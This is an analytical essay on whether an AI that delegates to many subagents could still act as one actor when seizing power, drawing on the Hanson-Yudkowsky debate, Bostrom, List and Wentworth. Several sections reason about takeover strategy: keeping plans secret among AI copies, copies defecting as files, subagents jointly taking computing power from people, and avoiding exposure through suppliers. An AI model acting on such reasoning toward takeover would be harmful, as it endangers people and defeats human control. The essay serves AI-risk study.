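# Does Delegating to Many Agents Turn an AI Takeover into Economic Competition?

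## The argument that delegation dissolves a takeover into competition

An AI trying to take over the world would have to run factories, laboratories, negotiations and defences in many places at once. Some argue that no single mind could make all the decisions required, so the AI would have to delegate most of them to subagents. These could be copies of itself or other models and programs, each with a task and some freedom to decide how to do it. On this view, a large enough population of subagents, perhaps coordinated by prices, would behave more like an economy than a strategist. An economy gets ahead of its rivals by making more at lower cost, so the AI would have to outproduce the rest of the world from a much smaller starting point and could not simply outwit it.

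If this argument is right, an AI's rise to power would look like the rise of a very successful firm or country, which other people can watch, copy, trade with and perhaps restrain. Otherwise, we can learn little about how dangerous an AI is from the number of subagents it employs.

### The debate and its vocabulary

The argument belongs to one side of a long dispute between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 they argued about whether an AI able to improve itself might do so very quickly, in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. They debated in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky supported the motion that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first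 movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs, and Hanson opposed it. The audience favoured the motion by 45 to 40 beforehand and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more undecided. The Institute published the posts and a transcript as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The discussion site LessWrong lists a further post by Hanson in 2014, and he discussed the subject again in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

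In the debate, "foom" meant very fast self-improvement by one local AI project that leaves the rest of the world behind. In 2013, Hanson restated Yudkowsky's view as a scenario in which a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement can change its own mental architecture and becomes able to take over the world in something like a weekend. The two disagreed less about speed than about whether growth would be local, with one project racing ahead while everyone else stood still. Hanson told the Jane Street audience that he thought machine intelligence would quite likely make the whole world economy grow much faster, and both men agree that he doubted the growth would be local.

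The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. An order with millions of officials below that level can still qualify. Yudkowsky's 2008 examples were a superintelligence with nanotechnology that it shares with nobody, a federated world government with its own military, and a "galactic operating system" under the control of an 80% majority vote. Bostrom also uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world against all opposition. Somebody might hold such a lead and never use it. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he defined a "winner-take-all" technology as one that tends to give some local entity the option of becoming a singleton, whether or not the entity takes it.

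### The argument in numbered steps

1. **Knowledge.** No single mind can gather and use all the knowledge that acting on the world requires.
2. **Delegation.** So an AI acting on the scale of the world must leave decisions to many agents.
3. **Separate goals.** Those agents will have partly separate goals.
4. **Economy.** So the whole behaves like an economy, and loses the unity and surprise of a single actor.
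5. **Competition.** An economy prevails over another only by producing more for less, and the world economy is larger.
6. **Conclusion.** So the AI must outcompete the world economy in order to take over.

The argument depends on the claim that the subagents have separate goals. Suppose a million subagents each know something different but all want exactly the same thing. They would need to communicate what they know, and might do it badly, but none of them would bargain for a share of the proceeds. For many decision-makers to form an economy, they must also have goals of their own and budgets to pursue them.

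The word "only" also makes the fifth step a strong claim, because it rules out force, theft and sabotage. A country that runs internally as a market can still use all three. A defender of the argument could say that a large population of subagents would be too disunited to plan an attack, but then the argument would again depend on the fourth step.

### What Hanson said, and what has to be added

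The numbered argument is a reconstruction. Its conclusion and material for several of its premises come from Hanson's writings and remarks. He gives some of the steps connecting them more fully than others, and the step from internal delegation to an economy is the one that most needs adding.

The conclusion is the part of the argument that we can most confidently attribute to Hanson. The post that opens his book with Yudkowsky imagines a company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until it can burst out and "take over the world". Hanson immediately explains this in economic terms, saying that the company's costs would by then be so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He described takeover the same way at Jane Street, where he said that a machine growing from small to very big in a basement was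 "outcompeting the entire rest of the world" as it grew.

He also gave reasons to think that the world would be hard to outcompete. Large nations and cities can grow larger because they start out large. A new city in the desert with a better street plan would not draw many people away from New York, because most of New York's value comes from the thousands of particular things people already do there. An isolated project also misses out on the improvements that everyone else shares. In 2008 Hanson imagined an AI project that found twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubled its effectiveness and so made it possible to find the next. This would multiply its effectiveness by about a million, which he thought was "nowhere near enough" to close the gap with the rest of the world.

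Hanson doesn't mention delegation in any of this reasoning. Even if the machine in the basement remains a single mind throughout, he describes its growth as a competition with everybody else. UberTool is a company whose tool developers presumably make many decisions for themselves, yet he treats it as one contender too. He finds UberTool's plan implausible because a closed process would have to beat an open one, and the number of people inside the company plays no part in that judgment.

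"Outcompete" also means different things in different texts. UberTool would win by underselling its rivals. In the summary Hanson wrote after the Jane Street debate, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the AI would have to acquire useful, specific knowledge faster than the entire rest of the world. A project could do that without having any customers. This matters for the fifth step, because an AI that had learned more than everyone else combined might not need to produce anything for less.

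#### Knowledge and delegation

Hanson comes closest to the opening premise in his distinction between architecture and content. He used "architecture" for the few general design features of a mind, and "content" for the many small, particular things it knows and can do. He thought that most mental power came from content, and that a machine in a basement would start far behind a civilisation that had been accumulating content for a very long time.

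That makes the knowledge vast and slow to collect, but it doesn't make it impossible for one mind to hold. In the Jane Street transcript, Hanson conceded that a head could be filled with far more than a human one holds and be vastly more powerful for it. He also conceded that a box with a mental capacity comparable to the rest of human civilisation could do a great deal, and that he would fear it. Asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could be enough to take over the world, he said he had no doubt of it. When Yudkowsky held up a mobile phone and asked whether that size would do too, Hanson said, "Probably." He always questioned how anything would come to have such a capacity, but he didn't see being a single thing as a further barrier once it did.

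So the strong form of the premise, that the relevant knowledge cannot be brought together in one place at all, needs another source, usually Friedrich Hayek's work on dispersed knowledge. A member of the Jane Street audience came closer to this strong form than either speaker. He said that however fast the machine thought, it would still have to deal with stock exchanges at their speed, and to learn mining and factory-building, which require a great deal of knowledge that quick thinking doesn't provide. Yudkowsky replied that a new kind of intelligence can build its own infrastructure, as humans did when they made factories without any access to the machinery of their own cells.

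Even if the knowledge is too much for one human-sized mind, the remedy could be one bigger mind, as Yudkowsky suggested, rather than many minds. He observed that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees are no match for one human. He inferred that adding capacity within an architecture yields far more than letting separate brains talk to each other. The comparison is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of species that also differ in language and culture, and Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture.

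Hanson's later account of intelligence doesn't establish the delegation premise. He told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. But a single mind with many specialised tools can still make every decision about when to use them. The tools would have to be agents for the premise to follow, which means they would need discretion of their own, and Hanson's remark leaves open whether they do.

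#### Separate goals

When delegates pursue their own ends, economists call the resulting trouble the agency problem. In a conversation with AI Impacts, Hanson called it "a standard problem in all human relationships and all organizations." He was answering a worry, which he attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that very intelligent agents would make the problem much worse. Christiano replied that this was not his point. Hanson said that the economic literature on agency does not show the problem to be worse when the agents are smart.

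This gives the third step some support, because if every organisation has agency problems, an AI with subagents may well have them too. But organisations function despite these problems. Armies fight wars and firms carry out mergers even though soldiers and employees have private aims, and those aims don't turn an army into a market. If smarter agents make these problems no worse, an AI's subagents might be no harder to hold together than the staff of a large company. The argument needs them to be much harder to hold together than that.

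Yudkowsky thought that an AI would handle agency problems better than a company does. In a 2008 comment in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he said that humans have bad agency problems partly because their attention is limited, whereas an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code. This directly challenges the third step, but it assumes that reading an adviser's code reveals what the adviser will do.

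#### From many agents to an economy

Yudkowsky gave the clearest description of an AI takeoff through an economy, though he did not expect it to happen. In his scenario, AI systems trade knowledge and skills widely, and together with their human owners they undergo a "collective FOOM" that none of them could manage alone. He rejected this scenario because AIs of different designs would store what they learn in incompatible forms. Two systems that had each formed a concept of an apple would in effect be thinking in different languages, and a system could usually learn something afresh more easily than it could import another's thoughts. Hanson answered that commercial developers work hard at shared standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

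The systems in that exchange form an economy because they have separate owners from the outset, so nobody ever controlled them all. The fourth step instead needs an account of how one owner's system becomes an economy by delegating work. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to that case, because subagents copied from one original would share a design and could easily pass their thoughts to each other. But this counts against the argument, since parts that can freely copy knowledge to each other have less reason to buy and sell it.

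Hanson came closer to describing an economy inside a mind when he suggested that AIs "might buy or sell mind parts", and that economists' models of product innovation already cover an AI redesigning itself. If minds are made of tradable parts, it does become harder to distinguish a thinker from a market. But he was describing parts that an AI could get from others, and an AI that builds its own parts has no seller to pay.

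The fourth step also claims that the takeover would lose the element of surprise, which leaks could explain. Hanson argued in the debate that secrets leak, so a team seldom gets far ahead of its rivals. His example was Silicon Valley, where employees take secrets with them when they change firms. Yudkowsky countered that organisations willing to pay for secrecy can have it, such as the National Security Agency. The leaks Hanson described depend on staff changing employers, so subagents that run on one owner's hardware and have nowhere else to work would leak much less, unless outsiders compromise them or they choose to defect.

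### Two things that "delegation" can mean

Much of the argument's plausibility comes from conflating two ways an AI might rely on others. One is internal delegation, in which the AI gives work to subagents inside a system it controls. The other is outside trade, in which it buys goods, services or ideas from people, firms or other AIs it does not control. An AI can do either without the other.

An AI that had a million subagents, its own power stations and its own chip factories, and bought nothing from anyone, would still face all the questions about delegation and separate goals. Its subagents may shirk, quarrel or work at cross purposes, and it may need internal prices to coordinate them. But it has no customers to win and no suppliers to pay, so the size of the world economy doesn't by itself force it to undercut anyone's prices. A larger world may well outdo it in research or weapons,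 but that is different from competing on price.

An AI that depends on outside suppliers faces competition and exposure whatever its internal structure. A single undivided mind that rents its computing power and buys its electricity has no subagents, so the steps about delegation, separate goals and a loss of unity don't apply to it. It must still offer its suppliers something they want, its purchases may reveal it, and the suppliers can cut it off.

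Internal delegation therefore matters for the second, third and fourth steps, and outside trade for the fifth. The first step supports outside trade as readily as internal delegation, because if other people have the knowledge an AI lacks, the AI may do better to buy the results of that knowledge than to send subagents to learn it. The surprise in the fourth step also depends on both, since an AI can lose it through a disloyal subagent or through a supplier who notices an odd order.

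Most of what Hanson says in the debate concerns a project's dealings with outsiders. His essay "Dreams of Autarky" criticises futurists who imagine small self-sufficient groups, and at Jane Street he argued that a project that doesn't share innovations with the rest of the world will fall behind it. Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" considers the opposite case, a project that has brought its suppliers' work in-house. The debate thus provides the delegation argument's best material on competition, but that material supports a claim about trade. The claim wouldn't apply to a project that needed no trade, however many subagents it had. Only conflict among its subagents could stop such a project from acting as a single agent.

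## When many agents count as one actor

Many agents with separate goals don't necessarily make an economy, since an army consists of such agents too. This is a problem for the fourth step of the argument, which holds that these agents add up to an economy and that the whole loses a single actor's unity and ability to surprise. Some other feature must distinguish an economy from an army.

### A singleton can have many members

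Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Neither power requires its members to agree about much. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. He would even count a world without any government as a singleton if all its advanced cultures had come to hold the same values.

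Yudkowsky's "galactic operating system", from *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), shows how little agreement a singleton needs. Its voters control a root account, the kind that can change anything on an ordinary computer. Changes need 80% of the vote, so any bloc with more than a fifth can stop one, and the system might go for years without deciding anything important. It would still be a singleton, because no other body could overrule it. One reader objected that when a group holds such power, struggles for control of the group matter most.

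Another reader, Russell, objected to the suggestion that a widely shared moral code would qualify as a singleton if it had some means of spreading and defending itself. He complained that on so broad a definition "we are already in a singleton". Bostrom's paper contains an answer, which is that every singleton can solve global coordination problems. The first such problem he lists is avoiding dangerous arms races, which the present world can't reliably do. Still, Russell had a point, because we can infer very little about how united a group's members are from the fact that it is a singleton.

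The definition also describes the world after any struggle for control is over. A singleton has no rival power for its members to defect to and no outside enemy to hide its plans from, so a loose federation might survive for a long time. An AI that is still trying to take over has rivals, and it may need much more discipline than it would afterwards. So these examples show that a system with many parts can be a single actor, but they don't show that a loosely organised system could win control.

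### Four tests of unity

For a system that still has rivals, four questions bear on whether it can act as one:

- Do the parts share a final goal, something they want for its own sake?
- Can the top redirect the parts' resources without buying their consent?
- Can a part leave and serve a rival?
- Can the whole keep a plan secret and carry it through?

All four are matters of degree, and the answers below are rough.

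| | Shared final goal | Top can redirect resources | Parts can leave for a rival | Can carry out a secret plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Only partly | Yes | At great risk | Yes |
| Firm | Only partly | Yes, for what it owns | Yes, staff can resign | Sometimes |
| National economy in peacetime | No | Only through tax and law | Often | No |
| Animal body | Very nearly | Yes | Almost never | Yes |
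| Population of AI copies | At the start, if the copies are exact | Yes, while the top controls the hardware | Only if someone else will run them | Probably, if few deal with outsiders |

Most soldiers care more about surviving, going home and perhaps getting promoted than about the government's war aims, but the command can still move a division. In June 1944 the Allies landed more than a hundred thousand men in Normandy while the German command still expected the main attack elsewhere. Most of those men learned where they were going only shortly before they sailed, so the secret didn't depend on all of them keeping quiet. An organisation can therefore grow very large without a proportional increase in the number of people who could betray its plans.

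Firms have less power to stop people from leaving. An employee can resign and take knowledge to a competitor, as in Hanson's Silicon Valley example. But the firm keeps its buildings, money and patents, and its managers can put them to a new use the next day. That control over assets is enough for a firm to launch a hostile bid, and a few firms, such as the East India Company, have conquered territory.

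A peacetime economy is the least like a single actor. Its members own their resources, can sell to foreigners, and have no common plan to keep secret. Yet early in 1942 the American government stopped the production of civilian cars, and the manufacturers turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. The companies kept the same shareholders and still expected to make a profit, but they became part of a war effort because the government could decide what their factories made.

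An animal body has trillions of cells, nearly all with the same genes, and most can pass those genes on only by helping the body reproduce. This is about as close to a shared final goal as anything in nature. When a cat chases a bird, its nervous system diverts blood from the gut to the muscles without any bargaining. Cancer is a kind of defection, but cancer cells almost never spread to another animal, except in rare contagious tumours such as the one that spreads among Tasmanian devils.

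A population of AI copies could resemble a single body if the copies keep the goals they began with, or an army if they don't. Whoever controls the hardware can pause a copy, delete it or give its computing power to another, while a general has no equally quick way to control soldiers. To defect, a disloyal copy needs another machine to run on, and usually someone willing to run it. If it has internet access and a rival wants it, defecting might be easier for it than for a soldier, because it can be transferred as a file.

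Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint a 2008 post in which Hanson quotes a passage about emulations, software copies of human brains that could do human work. According to the passage, a state with a lead in the technology could make sure that its emulations were nationalists or ideologues who monitored one another, and then use them to disarm the world's dictatorships. The passage also includes the argument that emulations obedient enough to keep their human owners rich are obedient enough for someone to use them to create a singleton.

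Hanson disliked framing new technology as war and hoped firms with emulations would seek profits and come to depend on one another. But he granted that one group might make the last breakthrough alone and gain enormous wealth. If that group believed it was in a total war, he wrote, it might refuse to cooperate with others and turn its lead into "an overwhelming military advantage". Such a group would presumably employ a great many emulated workers, so Hanson didn't treat their number as an obstacle to acting together.

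The cases suggest that whether many agents count as one actor depends less on a shared final goal than on who controls the resources and whether the parts are free to leave. A part that can leave with everything it needs to work has to be paid to stay. If most parts can do this, prices will coordinate them as orders coordinate an army, and we can reasonably call the result an economy. Secrecy also becomes difficult, because each part that learns of a plan can sell that information.

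### Group agency and the discursive dilemma

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some firms, courts, churches and states are agents "over and above their individual members". He counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings to bring them closer to what it would like.

List thinks that if we can't make sense of an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating each firm as a rational actor, and scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because treating them as an agent explains nothing further. Even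 workers on strike don't qualify merely by acting together.

List adds that a group can be an agent despite deep disagreements and power struggles among its members, so long as treating it as an agent remains indispensable for explaining what it does. Separate goals may therefore not be enough to show that many agents form an economy rather than a single actor. Both Cold War governments contained people who wanted very different things, and each could still threaten the other with nuclear weapons. But List's standard is fairly easy to meet. A company that sells toothpaste can be a group agent without being able to plan anything as hard as a takeover, so a group agent won't necessarily pass all four tests.

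Groups can also fail to be consistent when every member is. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who have developed a theory of group agency together, call attention to a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) includes an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether to grant a retrial, and the law requires one if the earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. They vote as follows:

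| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge's row is consistent. A wants a retrial because of the evidence, B wants one because of the confession, and C sees no ground for one. The bottom row is inconsistent because the court rejects each of the only two possible grounds by two votes to one, yet grants the retrial by the same margin. This happens because A and B support a retrial for different reasons, and neither reason wins a majority.

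The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the grounds and deducing the result. It then refuses the retrial, although two of its three judges believe the appellant should have one. If it instead votes only on the retrial, it grants one, but on no ground that a majority accepts. Judges can also manipulate the result by misstating their views. For example, if the court votes only on the grounds, B can get the retrial he thinks is right by pretending to agree with A about the evidence.

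Subagents that vote could have the same problem. Suppose three of them must decide whether to launch an operation, and either of two weaknesses in a rival's defences would justify it. If one subagent sees only the first weakness, another sees only the second, and the third sees neither, a majority will deny each weakness but a majority will also vote to launch. This would be a failure of procedure, and it doesn't support the claim that the subagents have become an economy. The judges may all want the law applied correctly, and they have nothing to sell to one another. An organisation can also fix the problem easily by setting the order of votes or letting one member decide. Copies of one AI might need such a fix less, because they could share all their evidence before voting.

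### Markets without a single utility function

The AI researcher John Wentworth came to a similar question from finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalled considering two ideas together. Under the efficient-market hypothesis, nobody can reliably extract money from a financial market. Under certain "coherence theorems", a system that trades and can't be drained of money must act as if it were maximising expected utility. This means we can assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome so that the system always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Wentworth wondered what the utilities would be for a market.

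He answered in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a market in general has no such numbers, because its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. In an example adapted from Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), Alice and Bob own peppers (p) and mushrooms (m). Alice cares more about peppers and has utility 2 ln p + ln m, while Bob cares more about mushrooms and has utility ln p + 2 ln m. Together they hold 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and an outsider offers 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

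If Alice owns almost everything, the trade changes her utility by about 2 ln(55/30) − ln 2, or +0.52, and the market accepts. If Bob owns almost everything, the trade changes his utility by about ln(55/30) − 2 ln 2, or −0.78, and the market refuses. The total stocks and the offer are the same in both cases, so no ranking of the totals can explain both decisions. Soares, an AI researcher who argued against Wentworth's conclusion, replied that we should rank assignments of goods to people instead. Wentworth answered that the market would still refuse any change that left one trader worse off, no matter how much the others would gain.

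#### A committee with two vetoes

Wentworth therefore compared such systems to a committee in which every member has a veto. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, gives a version with numbers. John and David share a pizza, and they change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Leaving out plain cheese, which both like least, they score the toppings like this:

| Topping | David | John |
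|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers mushroom or pepperoni, David refuses. But if they have mushroom and someone offers pepperoni, both accept. Suppose we try to describe the pair with one utility function that gives equal scores to toppings they won't switch between. Mushroom and anchovy must then score the same, and so must anchovy and pepperoni, which means mushroom and pepperoni must too. Yet the pair always swaps mushroom for pepperoni, so no such function exists.

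However, nobody can exploit the pair by leading them in a circle. Every change they accept raises both scores, so no series of accepted changes can bring them back to a topping they gave up. In this way, a system can avoid sure losses without having a single utility function.

In 2019 Wentworth concluded that a committee could be as good a model of a capable system as a single agent. He has since said that Soares convinced him this was wrong, because the members of such a committee can gain by signing a contract. Suppose John and David share a pizza topping, which is equally likely to start as mushroom or anchovy. They then get one offer, anchovy if they have mushroom or pepperoni if they have anchovy, and either of them can veto it. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so David's average score is 2 and John's is 1.5. If each promises to accept the offer he would have vetoed,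 David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. They then act as if they had a single ranking of pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

The deal needs adjusting when the chances are uneven. If they start with anchovy three times in four, the same promises would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, and he would refuse to sign. But he could promise to accept the pepperoni with a probability of one in three. His average would then rise to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

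Wentworth and Lorell don't claim a rigorous proof, and they list several difficulties. Members with different beliefs about future offers may find no terms that suit them all, and bargaining can break down. They may also need to revise the contract as they learn more. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth says that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side. Soares agrees that many existing systems pass up such gains, but he expects that any AI capable enough to be decisive will take them.

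Contracts also require enforcement, which AI systems might do better than people. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that binding agreements between powerful agents could be enforced by examining source code or by continuous monitoring. If subagents can bind themselves this way, they could act as one despite having separate goals, though this may depend on how well they bargain.

#### What the vetoes mean for an outsider

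Vetoes do give an outsider some protection. If a committee of subagents can attack a rival only with unanimous consent, the rival needs to win over just one of them to stop the attack. Members may also block one another. Two subagents might both want to defeat a rival but disagree on the plan, because each prefers the one that would leave it in charge. If they can't make a reliable agreement about how to divide the spoils, they may do nothing.

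But vetoes only protect the interests of those who hold them. John and David both like sausage best, so they will take a sausage pizza whatever they have now. If the sausage pizza belongs to someone else, neither has any reason to object on the owner's behalf. Subagents with different goals may all be better off with more computing power, energy and freedom from interference, and they could agree to take these from people without agreeing on what to use them for. A group without a common utility function may choose erratically or stall when its members' interests conflict, but it can still act quickly against an outsider when those interests coincide.

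### Two readings of the fourth step

The fourth step is true if the subagents have separate goals, hold resources that the AI at the top can't take back, can leave to work for a rival, and have no reliable way to bind themselves to each other. The AI at the top would then have to buy their cooperation, outsiders could bid for it too, and a plan that many subagents knew about would probably leak. That system would be an economy in the ordinary sense. But an AI can assign a task without giving the subagent lasting control of resources or the freedom to leave. A defender of the argument would have to show that acting on a global scale forces an AI to give subagents both.

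The step is false if it means that separate goals are enough to turn a group into an economy. Soldiers and the officials of any large state have separate goals, but their commanders and governments can still direct most of the resources they use and punish defectors. An AI that kept this kind of control over its subagents could prepare an attack in secret even if the subagents disagreed about a lot.

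## Whether dispersed knowledge forces an AI to delegate

The argument's first step is that an AI could not gather everything it needed to know in one place. If it could, it would have much less reason to let subagents decide things for themselves. This step relies on a case that the economist Friedrich Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) against governments that hoped to plan whole economies.

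### Two readings of Hayek

Some economists in Hayek's time thought that a planning board with enough information could direct an economy efficiently. Hayek answered that no board could ever have that information. He accepted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is spread across many people, and much of it soon goes out of date. He therefore wanted to leave the decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn most of what he needed about the rest of the economy from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, even though few of them know the mine has closed.

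On one reading of this argument, there is too much knowledge to send to a centre. People could state each fact if asked, but nobody could collect and process them all before they changed. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the solution that prices produce. If quantity and speed are the only obstacles, better networks and computers will reduce them.

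On the other reading, much of the knowledge can't be passed on at all. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words, as when they ride a bicycle. Some of it arises only as people act. For example, nobody knows whether a new product will sell until somebody tries to sell it. Hayek's 1945 essay gives this reading less support. He wrote that knowledge of local circumstances cannot enter into statistics because statistics lump together things that differ in quality or location, but a central computer with live video from every warehouse wouldn't have to do that.

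Hayek's planner also has a harder job than an AI that wants power, because the planner must serve people's ends, whose relative importance "only these individuals know". An AI with its own goal has to predict what people will do, but it doesn't have to weigh one person's wish for ice cream against another's wish for a shorter commute. It also doesn't have to use its knowledge perfectly, as long as it does better than opponents who have the same difficulty.

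Spreading decisions across markets also places a burden on traders. The standard mathematical model of a whole economy requires a market for every good in every possible future circumstance, so each trader would have to follow an enormous number of prices. In the short note *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wonders whether there is a general trade-off between the planner's burden and the traders' transaction costs. He calls the idea "seriously underbaked" and offers no proof, but an AI choosing how to organise itself would have to compare the planner's burden with the traders'.

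### A model in which AI moves control to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens both of Hayek's obstacles. AI can codify tacit knowledge by learning from recordings and sensor data what experts can't explain, and it can process far more of the knowledge that reaches a centre.

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, like the managers of two cafés and the head office of their chain. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. A manager who owns her café could earn something even if she fell out with head office, so ownership gives her a reason to try harder. If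 head office owns both cafés, it can coordinate them.

Two numbers decide between these advantages. The coordination multiplier, λ, is at least 1 and measures how much more valuable extra effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter, α, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the value of her extra effort a manager could produce without head office. Under central ownership, the part of a manager's incentive that depends on who owns the cafés is proportional to λ/6. Under local ownership it is proportional to 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership is therefore certain to produce more if

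λ > 1 + 3α.

For example, if a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, a multiplier above 1.6 is enough for central ownership to do better. Central ownership can also do better below that threshold if head office's own effort matters a great deal.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. They suppose that each café is useless without its manager's knowledge and that only the manager can hold that knowledge. Owning the cafés then does nothing to strengthen head office's incentives, but the managers' incentives are weaker if they don't own them, so local ownership is always better. Once AI can copy the knowledge to head office, the original condition applies again.

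They treat the limits of a central mind in the same way. With N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their businesses, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. A head office that can keep track of 10 cafés needs a multiplier above about 12, but one that can keep track of all 100 needs only about 1.2. This version assumes that the cafés are alike and that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor however many cafés the head office coordinates.

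The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three in retail. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. These trends fit the model, but they mostly predate powerful AI, and chains can grow for other reasons, such as lower purchasing costs. Concentration is also weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a large chain can leave many of them to its shops.

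For the delegation argument, the model's most important assumption is that the managers have their own interests from the start. They bear the burden of their own effort and bargain over the proceeds, so ownership affects how hard they work. If we replaced them with AI copies that wanted exactly what head office wanted, the copies would make the right effort whoever owned the cafés. They would still have to make the local decisions if they couldn't pass their knowledge to head office, but they wouldn't need property to motivate them. Because the model assumes separate goals, it can't show that dispersed knowledge creates them.

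### Knowledge that people can't hand over

The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* defends the second reading of Hayek against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, among others. Its main example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She couldn't list the cues in his posture and speech that made her suspicious. A model trained on recordings of such meetings might detect some of those cues, but somebody would first have to decide what to record, and that choice would draw on the same kind of judgment.

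Cosmos Institute concedes in its essay that self-driving cars are an awkward case. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory can't replace, and machines have since learned to drive. The institute replies that driving mostly involves seeing and moving, while a banker interprets people's intentions. That may well make the banker's skill harder to learn. But machines learned to drive without anyone spelling out the skill, so the fact that experts can't explain a skill doesn't show that machines can't learn it.

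If the essay is right that someone has to be in the room with the client, the AI could send a subagent. The subagent would learn about the client from experience, and that knowledge would stay with the subagent. This gives the AI a reason to delegate, but not yet a reason to give the subagent its own aims.

The essay says the bank manager judges well partly because she has "skin in the game", since a mistake could damage her reputation and her business. If good judgment always required a personal stake, dispersed knowledge would require delegates with separate interests, and the third step of the argument would follow from the first. But the essay's only support for that requirement is the story of the banker, and it allows that training by reward might produce something equivalent to a personal stake. People can also be very attentive to losses that fall on others, as when a surgeon operates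 carefully without sharing the patient's risk of dying.

The essay's other argument is that some knowledge doesn't exist until someone takes a chance. In 1979 Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched the Walkman although the company's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No planner could have known in advance that people would want one, because they didn't yet want one. An AI would therefore have to experiment, and some of its experiments would expose it to outsiders who might notice what it was doing. But Morita was near the top of a large company and overruled his colleagues, so his success is poor evidence that discovery needs many independent decision-makers. An AI could order a thousand different trials and expand the ones that worked.

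### Moving the problem into delegation

In their 2026 paper *Markets, agency, and trust*, the economist Lynne Kiesling, the philosopher Brennan McDavid and the engineer David Chassin doubt that AI removes Hayek's problem. They argue that AI agents move the problem into the relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and the agent who does it. Kiesling summarises the paper on her blog, Knowledge Problem.

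Their example is a household whose AI agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. The agent can follow prices much more closely than the family could. But the family can't tell it everything they want, partly because they don't know yet. They may find out how much they mind a cold kitchen only after having breakfast in one. They then change their instructions and decide how far to trust the agent next time. If they watched it constantly, they would lose most of the benefit of having it, so somebody has to design the system to be trustworthy.

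This limits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first channel, since nobody can codify a preference that its owner hasn't discovered. It matters less for an AI that delegates to exact copies, because each copy starts with everything the original knows about its own aims, including what it couldn't put into words. The copy and the original may still diverge later as they learn different things, and a subagent of another design may misunderstand its task from the start.

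Misunderstanding an instruction is different from having a separate goal. A loyal subagent that has misread its instructions may waste resources or ruin a plan, but it has no reason to resist correction or to demand payment for cooperating. Knowledge Problem draws on the economics of agency costs, which covers both imperfect alignment and the expense of monitoring. The delegation argument depends on imperfect alignment, which the household's difficulty in explaining itself doesn't establish.

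### Delay as a separate reason to delegate

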